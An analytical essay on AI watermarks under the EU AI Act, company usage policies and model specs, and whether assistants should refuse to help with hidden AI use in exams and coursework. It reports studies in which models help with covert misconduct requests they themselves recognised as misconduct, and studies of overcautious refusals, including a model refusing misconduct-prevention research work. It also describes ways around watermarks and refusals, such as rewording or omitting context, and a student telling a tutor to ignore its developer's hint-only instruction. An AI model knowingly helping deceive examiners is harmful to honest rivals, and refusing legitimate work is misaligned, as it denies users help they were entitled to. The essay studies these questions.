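The absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a student didn't use AI, because each mark covers only the products that apply it. Suppose 9% of students use hidden AI help. If they all pasted in marked text and the test caught 80% of it, finding no mark would lower the chance that a student had used AI from 9% to about 2%. If half of them used an unmarked product or rewrote the text, it would lower the chance only to about 6%. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out, because they control how the model picks words.

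### The EU's marking duty

Watermarks are spreading because European law now effectively requires them. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, says that the output of generative AI systems must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems.

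The duty falls on the companies that provide AI, not on students or job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, those who use AI have a separate duty to label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. An essay or a cover letter would not normally need a label.

The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. It asks for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detection work together, so that a judge does not have to try each company's detector. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In September, the European Commission's list of providers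 did not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that have not signed must still follow the law if they offer AI systems in the EU, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

Whether AI text is marked outside the EU depends on the company. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the marks to one region. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI is introducing watermarks in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the EU, though developers anywhere can opt in. An essay from ChatGPT may therefore be marked if a student requests it in Paris but not in London.

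Most teachers can't check for the marks yet. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that the company's detector is in private preview, though educational organisations can apply for access. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first. Universities also have to decide what a mark would mean. Hemmer's *UvA investigates impact of AI watermarks on its own chatbot* reports that the University of Amsterdam is studying how watermarks affect the chatbot it provides to its members. A watermark in an Amsterdam student's essay might show only that the student had used the university's chatbot.

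### Signed file records and company logs

Images and other files can carry a more explicit record under an open standard called C2PA, in which software attaches a cryptographically signed note identifying the product that made or processed the file. Claude adds one to supported file types such as PNG and JPEG, and anyone can check it with a free tool. Cameras can use the same standard, so an honest photographer can show a client the signed note, although a camera can also photograph an AI image on a screen.

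A valid signature is strong evidence, but the signed record is easy to remove by taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format. Text pasted into an essay never has one. Like Claude's watermark, Claude's signed record contains no information about the user.

An AI company could also keep logs and search them for a disputed text. According to Mondaq, an early draft of the EU code suggested logging or fingerprinting where other marks are unreliable, as they are for text. The final code makes both optional. A full log could reveal much more than a watermark, such as whether the student asked for an essay or only for corrections, and when. The time matters because a teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot to ask about it also adds the essay to the log.

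Such a search would cover one company's products and could miss text that the student had reworded. It would also require the company to keep private conversations, including those of people nobody suspects, and open them to outsiders. That seems far too great a loss of privacy for catching coursework cheats. A student who wants to prove that they only asked for corrections can show the teacher their own chat history, though the teacher can't be sure it is complete.

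### Comparing the methods

Only good supervision comes close to proving that a human did the work. Watermarks, signed records from AI products and company logs can show that someone used a particular AI product, but proving that a writer used none would require evidence about every product they could have used.

| Method | What it can show | How it fails | Money, privacy and access | Proves a human did the work? |
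|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | This candidate produced this script here | Hidden devices and notes | Rooms, staff and travel; searches | Nearly, if supervision is good |
| Remote supervision | The camera and screen showed no outside help | Devices out of view | Saves travel; films the home | Weak evidence |
| Oral questioning | The person understands the work now | Rehearsal; nerves | Staff time; harder for some speakers | No, but it tests understanding |
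| Drafts and keystrokes | Someone entered the text gradually | Retyped AI text | Cheap; keystroke records are intrusive | Weak evidence |
| Signed declaration | The person made a promise | Lying | Almost free | No |
| Text watermark | One company's AI probably wrote or edited the text | Rewriting; short texts; unmarked products | Checks free in principle, but access is limited | No |
| Signed file record | One product made or processed the file | Screenshots and conversion | Free to check; Claude's does not name the user | No |
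| AI company's logs | One product produced matching text | Rewording; other products; deleted logs | Storage; exposes private chats | No |

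## What AI companies ask of their assistants and how the assistants behave

Watermarks and company logs help only after someone has used an assistant. AI companies can also try to prevent hidden help by forbidding users to pass off AI work as their own and by training the assistant to decline some requests. A student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote may break OpenAI's rules for users, even though ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules for the model in writing it.

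### Rules for users

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". The ban appears in a list of fraudulent practices, alongside phishing and fake identity documents. It covers people who use other companies' products built on Claude, such as a student using a homework app.

Read literally, "permission or attribution" means that a user breaks the rule only if they have no permission and give no attribution. An applicant whose employer allows AI in cover letters has permission, so they need not mention Claude. A student who credits Claude in a course that bans AI has no permission but has given attribution, so they wouldn't break the rule either. Anthropic could reply that such attribution isn't "proper", but the wording doesn't make clear whether it is.

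The policy also bars customers from using Claude to convince people that they are talking to a human when they are not, which seems to rule out leaving a dating chat to a bot. It is less clear whether this covers someone who reads Claude's suggestion and sends it themselves. Customers who give legal, medical or financial advice based on Claude's recommendations must tell the recipients that AI helped produce it and have a qualified person review it beforehand. A lawyer who uses Claude to prepare documents for a client must therefore tell the client, but the policy does not require telling the court.

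OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid academic dishonesty. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 is narrower. It forbids deceptively claiming that a human alone created AI content. A student who falsely denies using Gemini breaks that rule, but one who says nothing may not.

These policies are hard to enforce. Anthropic monitors how people use Claude and may warn customers, restrict their access or close their accounts. But it sees only what happens in its own products, so it rarely learns whether a user handed in an essay.

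### OpenAI's rules for the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each rule has a level of authority. Developers and users can override lower-level rules, but nobody can override a "root" rule during a conversation. OpenAI has updated the document since, most recently in August 2026. The *Model Release Notes* list changes on matters such as teenage users, false premises and the model's own limits. They list no changes to the rules described here, though they also mention small edits without specifying them.

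The most relevant root rule tells the assistant not to help with illicit behaviour. How it applies depends on the intent the user states. The assistant should refuse a user who asks for help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and wants to know its volume, but it should answer a user who only asks for the volume of such a bomb. It should normally assume good intentions and never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so asking the second user whether they plan to build the bomb would also break the rule.

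If cheating in an exam counts as illicit, then by the same reasoning the assistant should refuse to help with a circuit problem when the user says they are sitting an exam that bans AI, but should help a user who just pastes in the problem. A cheat can therefore get help by not mentioning the exam. OpenAI accepts a similar result elsewhere in the document. An assistant that won't give tips on shoplifting may still describe common methods to someone who says they own a shop, and OpenAI treats any later abuse as human misuse rather than a fault in the model.

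Exam cheating may not count as illicit. The document's examples are much clearer offences, such as making bombs, shoplifting and forging a doctor's signature. Breaking a university's rules is usually not a crime, and breaking an unwritten expectation on a dating app is even less likely to be one.

OpenAI also says many breaches of its usage policies, such as spamming and scamming, are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on "how content is used after it is generated". It mainly deals with them outside the model, for example through monitoring. Handing in an AI-written essay is similar, since the dishonesty lies in the student presenting the essay as their own work.

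OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two reasons for this approach. The assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its answer. And if OpenAI trained its models to obey only instructions the company considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

For the same reason, the assistant must not enforce laws or morality, for instance by reporting a user on its own initiative. The company itself may refer a case to the police after human review, but only if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, so it would not refer a student for cheating.

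By default, the assistant should assume that people want to learn and improve themselves, and briefly point out when a request seems to conflict with their long-term goals. For example, it could tell a student that copying a solution won't prepare them for the exam, but it should then respect the student's decision.

A school can get firmer behaviour by building its own tutor on an OpenAI model. In one of the document's examples, a developer tells the assistant to give a 14- or 15-year-old hints instead of answers. If the student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve a problem about the dimensions of a garden, it should keep giving hints, because the developer's instructions outrank the student's. But the same student can get the answer from ordinary ChatGPT in another window.

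### Lying for the user

People who hide an assistant's help sometimes ask it to write something false. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should not mislead users, developers or third parties by stating falsehoods or deliberately leaving out important information. But this is a user-level rule, so an explicit instruction can override it.

Suppose a student tells ChatGPT to write an email assuring a teacher that they did not use AI. The email would go against the default honesty rule, which covers third parties such as the teacher, but the student's explicit instruction overrides that rule. ChatGPT would need another reason to refuse, such as the rule on illicit behaviour. OpenAI notes that using a model's output to mislead others may still break its usage policies, which again makes the user responsible.

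Compared with OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and less on ranked rules, and it is stricter about the assistant's own honesty. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and this includes telling white lies. A developer may give Claude a different name and ask it not to reveal which model a product uses, but Claude should not deny being Claude. OpenAI allows more in a similar case. In one of its examples, a developer tells a bot called Fred to hide that it is based on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves of Fred answering that it is "not sure".

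The constitution's honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts as itself. When Claude writes "I've loved climbing since I was a child" for somebody's dating profile, the claim is the user's. Whether Claude should write it depends on the constitution's guidance about harm and its professional standards, one of which is not to deceive third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for. That standard is not an absolute ban, because Claude has to weigh it against others. OpenAI's honesty rule protects third parties directly but a user can override it, while Anthropic's is much harder to override but does not cover text Claude drafts in a user's name.

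### Recognising misconduct and helping anyway

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its published rules for their behaviour, the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches the wrong lesson. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of test scenarios the company has released for measuring how well the models follow these rules.

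The best evidence on requests of this kind concerns scientific misconduct. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight models from six companies on 1,350 prompts. The prompts come from 270 research scenarios, covering offences such as fabricating data, plagiarism and false authorship. Each scenario has five versions. Four are requests for help with misconduct, ranging from very open to very covert, and the fifth is an honest request about the same research.

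A covert request can look like ordinary editing. In one example, the user asks the assistant to shorten a description of methods and leave out that some training images were synthetic. Like undisclosed AI help, granting such a request would keep a reader from learning how someone did the work, though the prompts do not test undisclosed AI help.

The researchers gave each model the prompts in two separate tests. In one, they asked whether carrying out the request would be misconduct. In the other, they told the model to carry it out. The models labeled 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct in the first test but refused only about a third of them in the second. They refused 85% of the most open requests.

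The 91% probably overstates how well the models understand misconduct, because they also applied the label to about a quarter of the honest requests. Models tend to find wrongdoing when asked to look for it. Still, the gap between the two rates shows that they can usually tell misconduct from honest requests. Meguimtsop and Acuna also point out that a model might recognise a problem when asked about it but not consider it while doing the task, so the study does not show that the models knowingly helped.

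The models varied widely around this average. Of all the requests that each model had itself called misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% and GPT-4o with 72.5%. Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B each refused fewer than 9% of the most covert requests, so the other five models must have refused about half of them on average. None of the eight is among the strongest models now available, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The older models are still relevant if people can download them or use them through other products.

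Small changes in wording affected the refusal rate. The researchers had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite some of the prompts, changing one feature at a time, and kept 116 of the results. When the new version spelled out the facts that the user wanted to hide, the refusal rate rose from 49% to 65%. When it mentioned the user's personal motive, the rate rose from 55% to 63%. Fable 5.1 refused to rewrite 40 of the 200 prompts it received, although the rewriting was for research on preventing misconduct.

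The largest change came from rephrasing an instruction as a question about whether the action was acceptable, which raised refusals from 52% to 88%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because "no" can be a proper answer to such a question. By saying no, the model declines to endorse the misconduct, but the user hadn't asked it to do anything.

### What extra instructions achieve

The same study tested two system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. One told the model to state whether the request would help with misconduct or questionable research before responding to it. The other listed ten principles of responsible research and told the model not to help anyone break them.

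| Requests refused | No system prompt | Assess the request first | Ten principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misconduct requests | 58% | 87% | 86% |
| Most covert misconduct requests | 33% | 76% | 71% |
| Honest requests | 2% | 6% | 4% |

Both prompts worked well on average, but their effect varied by model. The instruction to assess the request first raised DeepSeek V3.2's refusal rate for the most covert requests from 8.5% to 86%, but raised Llama 4 Maverick's only from 5.6% to 31.1%.

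The increase in wrong refusals looks small, but four-fifths of the prompts in the test asked for help with misconduct. Among real users, the share is surely much lower. If it were 1%, 100 of every 10,000 requests would be dishonest and 9,900 would be honest. At the study's rates, a model told to assess each request first would refuse 29 more dishonest requests and 396 more honest ones, or about 14 honest requests for each dishonest one. A model given the ten principles instead would refuse 28 more dishonest requests and 198 more honest ones, or about seven for each.

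That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the study's honest requests come from the same scenarios as the dishonest ones and so are more likely to look suspicious than a typical question about statistics. But the calculation shows why a company might hesitate to give its assistant such instructions for all users. The instructions make more sense in a product for research laboratories, where the principles apply to most of the work and a scientist who is wrongly refused can explain the request.

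### Refusing to help people break bad rules

Assistants can also refuse too much. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 configurations of models from seven families to help people evade rules that did not deserve obedience. A rule could fail in four ways:

- The authority had no right to impose it.
- Its content was unjust, arbitrary or obsolete.
- Someone was applying it unfairly, for example retroactively.
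- It was a good rule, but the user had a compelling reason for an exception.

An AI model wrote the requests, which read like informal pleas for help. The 1,290 requests include 91 about schools and 119 about workplaces, as well as some about good rules, included for comparison. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the supposedly bad rule, or in which the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave the assistant a separate reason to refuse. Every user asked for help breaking the rule, not for help writing a complaint or finding a lawyer.

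The models refused 75.4% of requests to evade indefensible rules. In 57.5% of cases they addressed why the rule did not deserve obedience, but often they still did not help. Pattison and colleagues call this "blind refusal" and consider it a failure of moral reasoning.

The models' caution is partly justified, because in a real conversation an assistant gets only the user's side, and almost anyone can make a rule they dislike sound absurd. A student who describes an exam's AI ban as pointless and outdated may be leaving out the examiner's reasons. The study avoids this problem by stating the relevant facts in each case, but an assistant cannot check a real user's story. Still, this caution is hard to reconcile with how readily assistants help when a user gives no reason at all.

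### How both findings can be true

One study finds that assistants help too readily with misconduct, and the other, *Blind Refusal*, finds that they refuse too readily to help people break bad rules. The results most likely differ because assistants respond strongly to how a request is worded. Every user in *Blind Refusal* openly asks to get around a rule, while the most covert users in the misconduct study ask for what looks like routine editing and never mention breaking a rule.

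The rewritten prompts support this explanation. When the researchers spelled out what the user wanted to hide, refusals rose by 16 percentage points, even though the misconduct was the same. Assistants also refused open requests at high rates in both studies, 85% for the most blatant misconduct and 75.4% for evading indefensible rules, although only the misconduct deserved refusal.

Differences between the models probably explain less of the contrast, because both studies tested models from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.5 generations. But the misconduct study also included several models that rarely refused covert requests, which lowered its average refusal rate. Nobody seems to have given both sets of requests to the same models and judged the answers by the same standard, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast comes from wording alone.

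When people seek hidden AI help, assistants are at present more likely to refuse those who are open about breaking a rule, which can favour the wrong person. Suppose a disabled candidate's exam rules make no exception for a harmless support tool. If the candidate explains this and asks for help getting around the rule, the assistant will probably refuse, but a candidate who pastes in an exam question without comment will probably get the answer. Whether assistants should refuse either of them is a separate question.

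### Study modes and exam-time shutdowns

Companies can also change the product so that the assistant doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions. In 2025 Anthropic introduced learning mode, OpenAI introduced study mode and Google introduced Guided Learning. In these modes, the assistant asks questions, offers hints and checks whether the student has understood, instead of giving the answer straight away.

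Some evidence suggests that this kind of design helps. In the Turkish trial where unrestricted GPT-4 harmed students' exam results, another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers. Those students did much better than the control group while practising and about as well in the exam, so the hints prevented most of the harm.

Study modes do little to prevent cheating, because a student who has decided to cheat has no reason to turn one on and can usually switch it off or open another assistant. They suit people who want to learn but are tempted by an easy answer.

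Chinese companies have gone further during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. In June 2025, Bloomberg reported that several of them, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot (which makes Kimi), had disabled photo recognition in their chatbots during exam hours so that nobody could photograph a question and get the answer. The restriction applied to everyone, including people with no connection to the exam.

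This measure works even if a candidate doesn't mention the exam. No one is accused of cheating, and users lose one feature for only a few hours on a few days. But it depends on conditions that most exams do not meet. Millions of candidates sit the gaokao at the same time, on dates known months in advance, and the main companies all took part. Universities hold exams somewhere in the world on almost every weekday of the year, so an assistant that went offline for all of them would hardly ever be available. A shutdown also doesn't affect models that candidates have downloaded to their own devices.

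## Whether an assistant should refuse

A candidate tells an assistant that they are sitting an exam that bans AI, pastes in a question and asks for the answer. The main argument for refusing is that an assistant that answers makes the cheating possible and so becomes complicit, meaning that it contributes to a wrong that someone else commits.

### The complicity argument

The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin have worked out in detail what makes someone complicit. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, sets out their minimal conditions. The accomplice must voluntarily do something that contributes causally to another person's wrong. They must also know, or be in a position where they should know, that the other person is doing or planning wrong and that their own act will contribute to it. Applied to hidden AI help, the argument runs:

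1. The user will wrong the judge or rivals by breaking an accepted rule, deceiving someone or taking an unfair share.
2. The assistant knows this, or should know it.
3. Knowingly supplying the means for a wrong is itself wrong.
4. So the assistant should refuse.

Even if the argument's premises are true, its conclusion is slightly too strong. Lepora and Goodin (2013) hold in *On Complicity and Compromise* that complicity is wrong in itself but may still be the right choice if nothing else would achieve some greater good. The argument therefore gives the assistant a reason to refuse, but better reasons could outweigh it.

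It is debatable whether an AI system can know anything or do wrong. If it can't, the argument applies to the company that decides how the assistant responds, and "knows" means only that the conversation contains the relevant information. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) uses the legal idea in this way and calls a model's help with an illegal request "complicit facilitation".

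### The same answer serves study and cheating

A worked solution to a circuit problem is as useful for revision as for cheating, and an assistant that helps a user revise isn't contributing to any wrongdoing. Even a user who is sitting an exam may be doing nothing wrong. Under CSUN's *University Catalog* (2026), students at California State University, Northridge must assume that an exam prohibits AI unless the instructor has authorised it. Two candidates there could ask an assistant the same question in different exams, one with permission and one without.

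This is a good objection to refusing circuit problems in general, but not to refusing a user who has said that the exam bans AI, because that user has ruled out the innocent explanations. The case of a user who mentions an exam but not its rules is less clear, though Northridge's default suggests that the assistant should expect a ban.

### What the assistant should know

Most users don't explain what they will do with an answer, so the assistant usually doesn't know enough to be complicit. The "should know" standard is meant to stop people from escaping blame by not thinking about the obvious, and the law on essay-selling uses a similar one. California's *Education Code section 66400* (Public.Law) bars anyone from preparing a term paper for a fee if they should reasonably have known that someone would submit it for academic credit.

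In England, the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* makes it an offence to complete an assignment commercially for a student who must do it personally. Suppliers have a defence if they did not know that the student had to complete it personally, and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. But a standard contract term saying that the student won't submit the work is not enough to prove this defence. The Act also covers material that a supplier prepares for a particular assignment, but exempts textbooks and other generally available material.

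Parliament passed the Act before ChatGPT existed, and it is unclear how the Act applies to a general assistant, but its reasoning is still relevant. An essay that an assistant writes for one student's assignment is more like an essay mill's product than a textbook. If a company knew that a user was cheating, a ban in its terms of use would be a poor excuse.

It seems fair to expect an assistant, as a matter of reasonable diligence, to use what the user has told it, but not to investigate. Asking every user what the answer is for would do little good, because a cheat can say "practice" and everyone else has to answer an irritating question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) adds that a user who gives a false reason takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows.

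### Whether supplying the means is wrong

Criminal law often holds people responsible for knowingly helping with a crime, even if they don't want it to succeed. *Against Accomplice Liability* gives the example of a gun trader who sells a customer a gun knowing that he wants to kill someone. She doesn't particularly want the victim to die, but she would still be guilty of murder as a secondary party. Universities apply a milder version of this principle. California State University, Dominguez Hills's *Academic Catalog 2025-2026* (2025) counts knowingly helping someone else break the university's academic integrity code as dishonesty. A classmate who texted answers into an exam room would break that rule.

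In March 2026, however, the US Supreme Court reversed a billion-dollar copyright verdict against the internet provider Cox. The court held that knowing some subscribers were infringing copyright and continuing to serve them did not by itself make Cox liable (Crouch 2026, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*). A provider is liable only if it induces the infringement or offers a service tailored to it.

The Cox decision covers only copyright, and a company can act wrongly without being legally liable. Under the court's test, though, Cluely's invitation to "cheat on everything" looks like inducement, whereas a general assistant, like internet access, has many honest uses. But a general assistant is more directly involved than Cox was, because it reads the exam question and writes the answer, while Cox only carried data that others had composed.

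*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, lists four things that determine an accomplice's blame: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for their act, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. An assistant that writes a whole essay contributes an unusually large share, nearly everything except the submission. But it doesn't share the student's purpose, and a dishonest essay is a far smaller wrong than a murder. Helping a known cheat is therefore wrong, but not gravely so.

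An assistant can also do wrong itself, not just help someone else do it. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin distinguish accomplices from people who commit a wrong jointly and each bear full responsibility for it. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), Gardner counts deceit among the wrongs that nobody can commit through another person. A student who submits an assistant's essay is therefore the one who deceives the teacher, and the assistant is at most an accomplice. But when someone leaves a bot to chat with a dating match, the bot sends the misleading messages itself, so it can't be excused on the grounds that it only supplied the means.

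### Another system would help anyway

When an assistant refuses to write a student's essay, the student can get it from another assistant in a minute, so the refusal may do no good.

Gardner discusses an arms dealer who makes the same excuse, that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. Gardner replies that the dealer must justify his own sales, and that he can use his competitors' sales to do so only if he sells in order to prevent theirs, which he plainly doesn't. An AI company could make a slightly better case by saying that it helps cheats so that they don't use products built for cheating. But the examiner would receive the same dishonest script either way.

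Help can also contribute to a wrong without being necessary for it. Katz imagines a measure that needs three votes to pass and gets four. No single vote is necessary, but each of the four voters helps to pass it. Katz thinks a shopper who buys from an unethical retailer with a million customers also contributes, but so little that the purchase is usually not wrong overall. When a candidate hands in an assistant's answer, the assistant's contribution is not tiny.

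Christopher Kutz, another philosopher of complicity, goes further and argues that intentionally taking part in a shared wrong is enough for complicity, even without a causal contribution. Gardner thinks Kutz gives up the causal requirement too quickly. Kutz's view would also be hard to apply to a general assistant, because answering a question is not obviously joining in the user's plan.

These replies show that an assistant still has to justify helping, but not that refusing prevents any harm. If refusing prevents none, the inconvenience to honest users counts for more. People also seem to consider whether someone's action made a difference when they judge responsibility. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg model how much responsibility people assign to someone by estimating how likely the outcome would have been to differ with another person in their place. So the availability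 of other systems weakens the case for refusing but doesn't remove it.

### The case for helping

People who think assistants should help point out that ghostwriting is lawful and common. Politicians use speechwriters, and many celebrities pay someone to write their memoirs. This is a good reason for an assistant to draft speeches, toasts and business letters without asking who will get the credit. The argument doesn't extend to coursework, where the English and Californian laws forbid selling the same service.

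Another defence of helping is that adults are responsible for their own conduct. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives, even risky ones. But a cheat's choice also affects the people they compete against, who never agreed to it. The cheat's responsibility also doesn't cancel that of whoever helped. English law even makes it an offence for a company to supply an essay-writing service to a student, though not for the student merely to use it.

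Assistants are also poor judges of other people's rules, and they rarely see the course policy. When Pattison and colleagues asked models to help users evade rules, Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests about indefensible rules but also with a third of those about good ones. The GPT-5.4 models rarely helped users evade good rules, but they helped with fewer than 11% of the requests about indefensible ones. Neither company's models were good at telling the two apart. This supports giving users the benefit of the doubt about coursework. It is much less relevant when the user has stated the rule, because the assistant can then read the rule instead of guessing.

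The last argument for helping is that some rules are unjust. If people have no duty to obey a rule, breaking it may wrong nobody, and then the helper is not complicit in any wrong. A plausible example is a disabled candidate who uses a harmless support tool despite an exam's blanket ban. Pattison and colleagues add that people used to share ways around bad rules on public forums. If they now ask assistants that always refuse, that knowledge will become harder to find.

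However, even when an AI ban is pointless, applicants who obey it lose out to anyone who secretly breaks it. The fact that a rule is unjust is therefore a better reason to help someone whose tool doesn't affect the ability being tested than to help someone who wants to use a tool to beat rivals.

### One reply to everyone who sends the same message

The arguments so far mostly concern a single user. In practice, many people send nearly identical messages and the assistant cannot tell which of them are cheating, so it has to respond to all of them in the same way.

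Askell and colleagues therefore suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to the whole group. They call Claude's decisions "more like policies than individual choices". Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would do harm. Claude can help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large. Cheating in a university exam is much closer to harmless than to catastrophic.

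The company behind an assistant may know that three in ten people who ask for a certain kind of essay will submit it dishonestly, without knowing which three. A shop that sells kitchen knives similarly knows that a few customers will misuse them, and hardly anyone calls the shop complicit in those crimes. The company can weigh the proportion of dishonest users when deciding how the assistant should respond, but when a user announces an intention to cheat, it knows directly of a particular wrong.

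If an assistant refuses to help an honest student because other people cheat, the student can fairly complain. But helping everyone harms the people who compete against the cheats, and they are not part of the conversation.

### A simple rule for refusing

Anthropic's constitution lists factors to weigh, including the probability of harm, its severity and whether the user could get the same help elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, calls the list "very good, but also very vague", because it doesn't explain how to balance them. For hidden help, one simple way is to refuse when

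*p* × *s* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

where

- *p* is the share of senders who would misuse the answer,
- *s* is the share of those misusers whom a refusal would stop,
- *h* is the harm that one misuse does, and
- *b* is the benefit of the answer to one honest sender.

The left side is the harm that refusing prevents, per sender, and the right side is the benefit that it takes from honest people.

Suppose that *s* = 0.3, *h* = 4 and *b* = 1, so one misuse does four times as much harm as helping one honest sender does good. The numbers here are illustrative, and *s* is especially hard to estimate. If 1,000 people ask for an essay and *p* = 0.3, then 300 of them would misuse it. Refusing all 1,000 would stop 90 of the 300 and prevent 360 units of harm, but the 700 honest senders would lose 700 units of benefit. That is 0.36 units of harm prevented per sender against 0.70 units of benefit lost,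 so the assistant should help.

If a user says they are sitting an exam, *p* might be 0.95. The few honest senders might be people whose exam allows AI, or teachers testing the assistant. Refusing then prevents 1.14 units of harm per sender and causes only 0.05, so the assistant should refuse.

The value of *s* falls as it becomes easier for cheats to switch to another system. The rule is equivalent to refusing when *p* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *sh*), which gives the thresholds in this table.

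| Share of misusers a refusal stops (*s*) | Refuse if *p* is above | Essay request (*p* = 0.3) | Live exam question (*p* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1.20 against 0.70: refuse | 3.80 against 0.05: refuse |
| 30% | 45% | 0.36 against 0.70: help | 1.14 against 0.05: refuse |
| 5% | 83% | 0.06 against 0.70: help | 0.19 against 0.05: refuse |
| 1% | 96% | 0.012 against 0.70: help | 0.038 against 0.05: help |

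In live exams, refusing is right as long as it stops more than about 1.3% of cheats. It probably stops more than that, because a candidate with ten minutes left may well not have time to try a second assistant.

The result for essays is less certain, because honest users can switch assistants too. The rule assumes that they lose the whole benefit when refused. If 70% of them got the essay elsewhere, like the cheats, the loss from refusing would fall from 0.70 to about 0.21, and refusing would be better. Helping remains right only if honest users who are refused lose more than about half the benefit on average. They may well lose that much, because cheats have more reason to reword a request or try another system, while an honest person may feel accused and give up.

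The rule also leaves out Gardner's point that an accomplice bears some responsibility even if the wrong would have happened anyway. Adding a small penalty, *c*, for each time the assistant helps a cheat changes the left side to *p* × (*sh* + *c*). Even if refusals stopped nobody, the assistant should then refuse the live exam question whenever *c* is above about 0.05, a twentieth of the benefit to one honest user. Askell and colleagues seem to accept something like this penalty, since they say that giving out plainly harmful instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude, even if the user could find them elsewhere. For the essay request, *c* would have to be above 1.1 to change the answer, which is a large penalty for helping someone whose intentions the assistant doesn't know.

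Each company's *s* also depends partly on what the other companies do. If each helps because the others would, one company's refusal stops hardly anyone. But if the main companies all refused live exam questions, *s* would rise for all of them, as it presumably did when Chinese companies restricted their chatbots during the gaokao.

The rule leads to a different answer once cheats stop mentioning the exam. If 50 of every 1,000 people who paste in a circuit problem with no context are cheating, refusing everyone would stop 15 of the 50 cheats and deny an answer to the 950 people who aren't cheating.

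## Warning, marking, reporting and helping to hide

An assistant that doesn't refuse a request can still "flag" it, which can mean three things. It can warn the user that a rule may forbid the help. The assistant, or the company behind it, can mark the text as AI-written. Or the assistant can report the user to the judge. A warning goes only to the user, but a mark or a report can reveal to the judge what the user wants to keep quiet.

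### Warning the user

The best argument for warnings is that many people don't know the rules, as Newton's survey of British students suggested. A warning such as "Some courses don't allow this, so check yours" helps these people and leaves the decision to them.

A short warning also takes little time to read. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an essay, 300 of them would submit it dishonestly, and each person spends five seconds reading the warning. Together they spend about 83 minutes. If only 15 of the 300 check the rule and change their minds, each dishonest essay prevented takes less than six minutes of reading. Refusing everyone would probably stop more of the 300, but it would also turn away the other 700.

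The main objection is that warnings become nagging. A student who asks for help 200 times a year doesn't need 200 reminders and will soon stop reading them. Askell and colleagues count needless warnings and unrequested moralising as failures on Claude's part, along with refusing reasonable requests. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. If the assistant raises a concern about a user's long-term goals, it should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

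These are good objections to frequent or preachy warnings, but not to a short, well-placed one. An assistant could warn once per conversation, when something, such as a pasted assignment sheet, suggests that the user will be judged under rules. The warning should mention the rule without commenting on the user's character. But if users say that their exam bans AI, a warning tells them nothing new, and the assistant has to choose between helping and refusing.

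### Marking the text

A mark can be a watermark that the company puts into whatever its model writes, or a visible line such as "Drafted with AI". Either can show the person judging the user that AI was involved, without anyone having to guess what the user intends. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list deception, impersonation and fraud among the risks that the EU's transparency rules are meant to reduce.

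Anyone can delete a visible line, and dishonest users will, so a judge who sees no line learns almost nothing. Honest users will leave it in and lose some of the judge's trust, as people who disclose AI use generally do.

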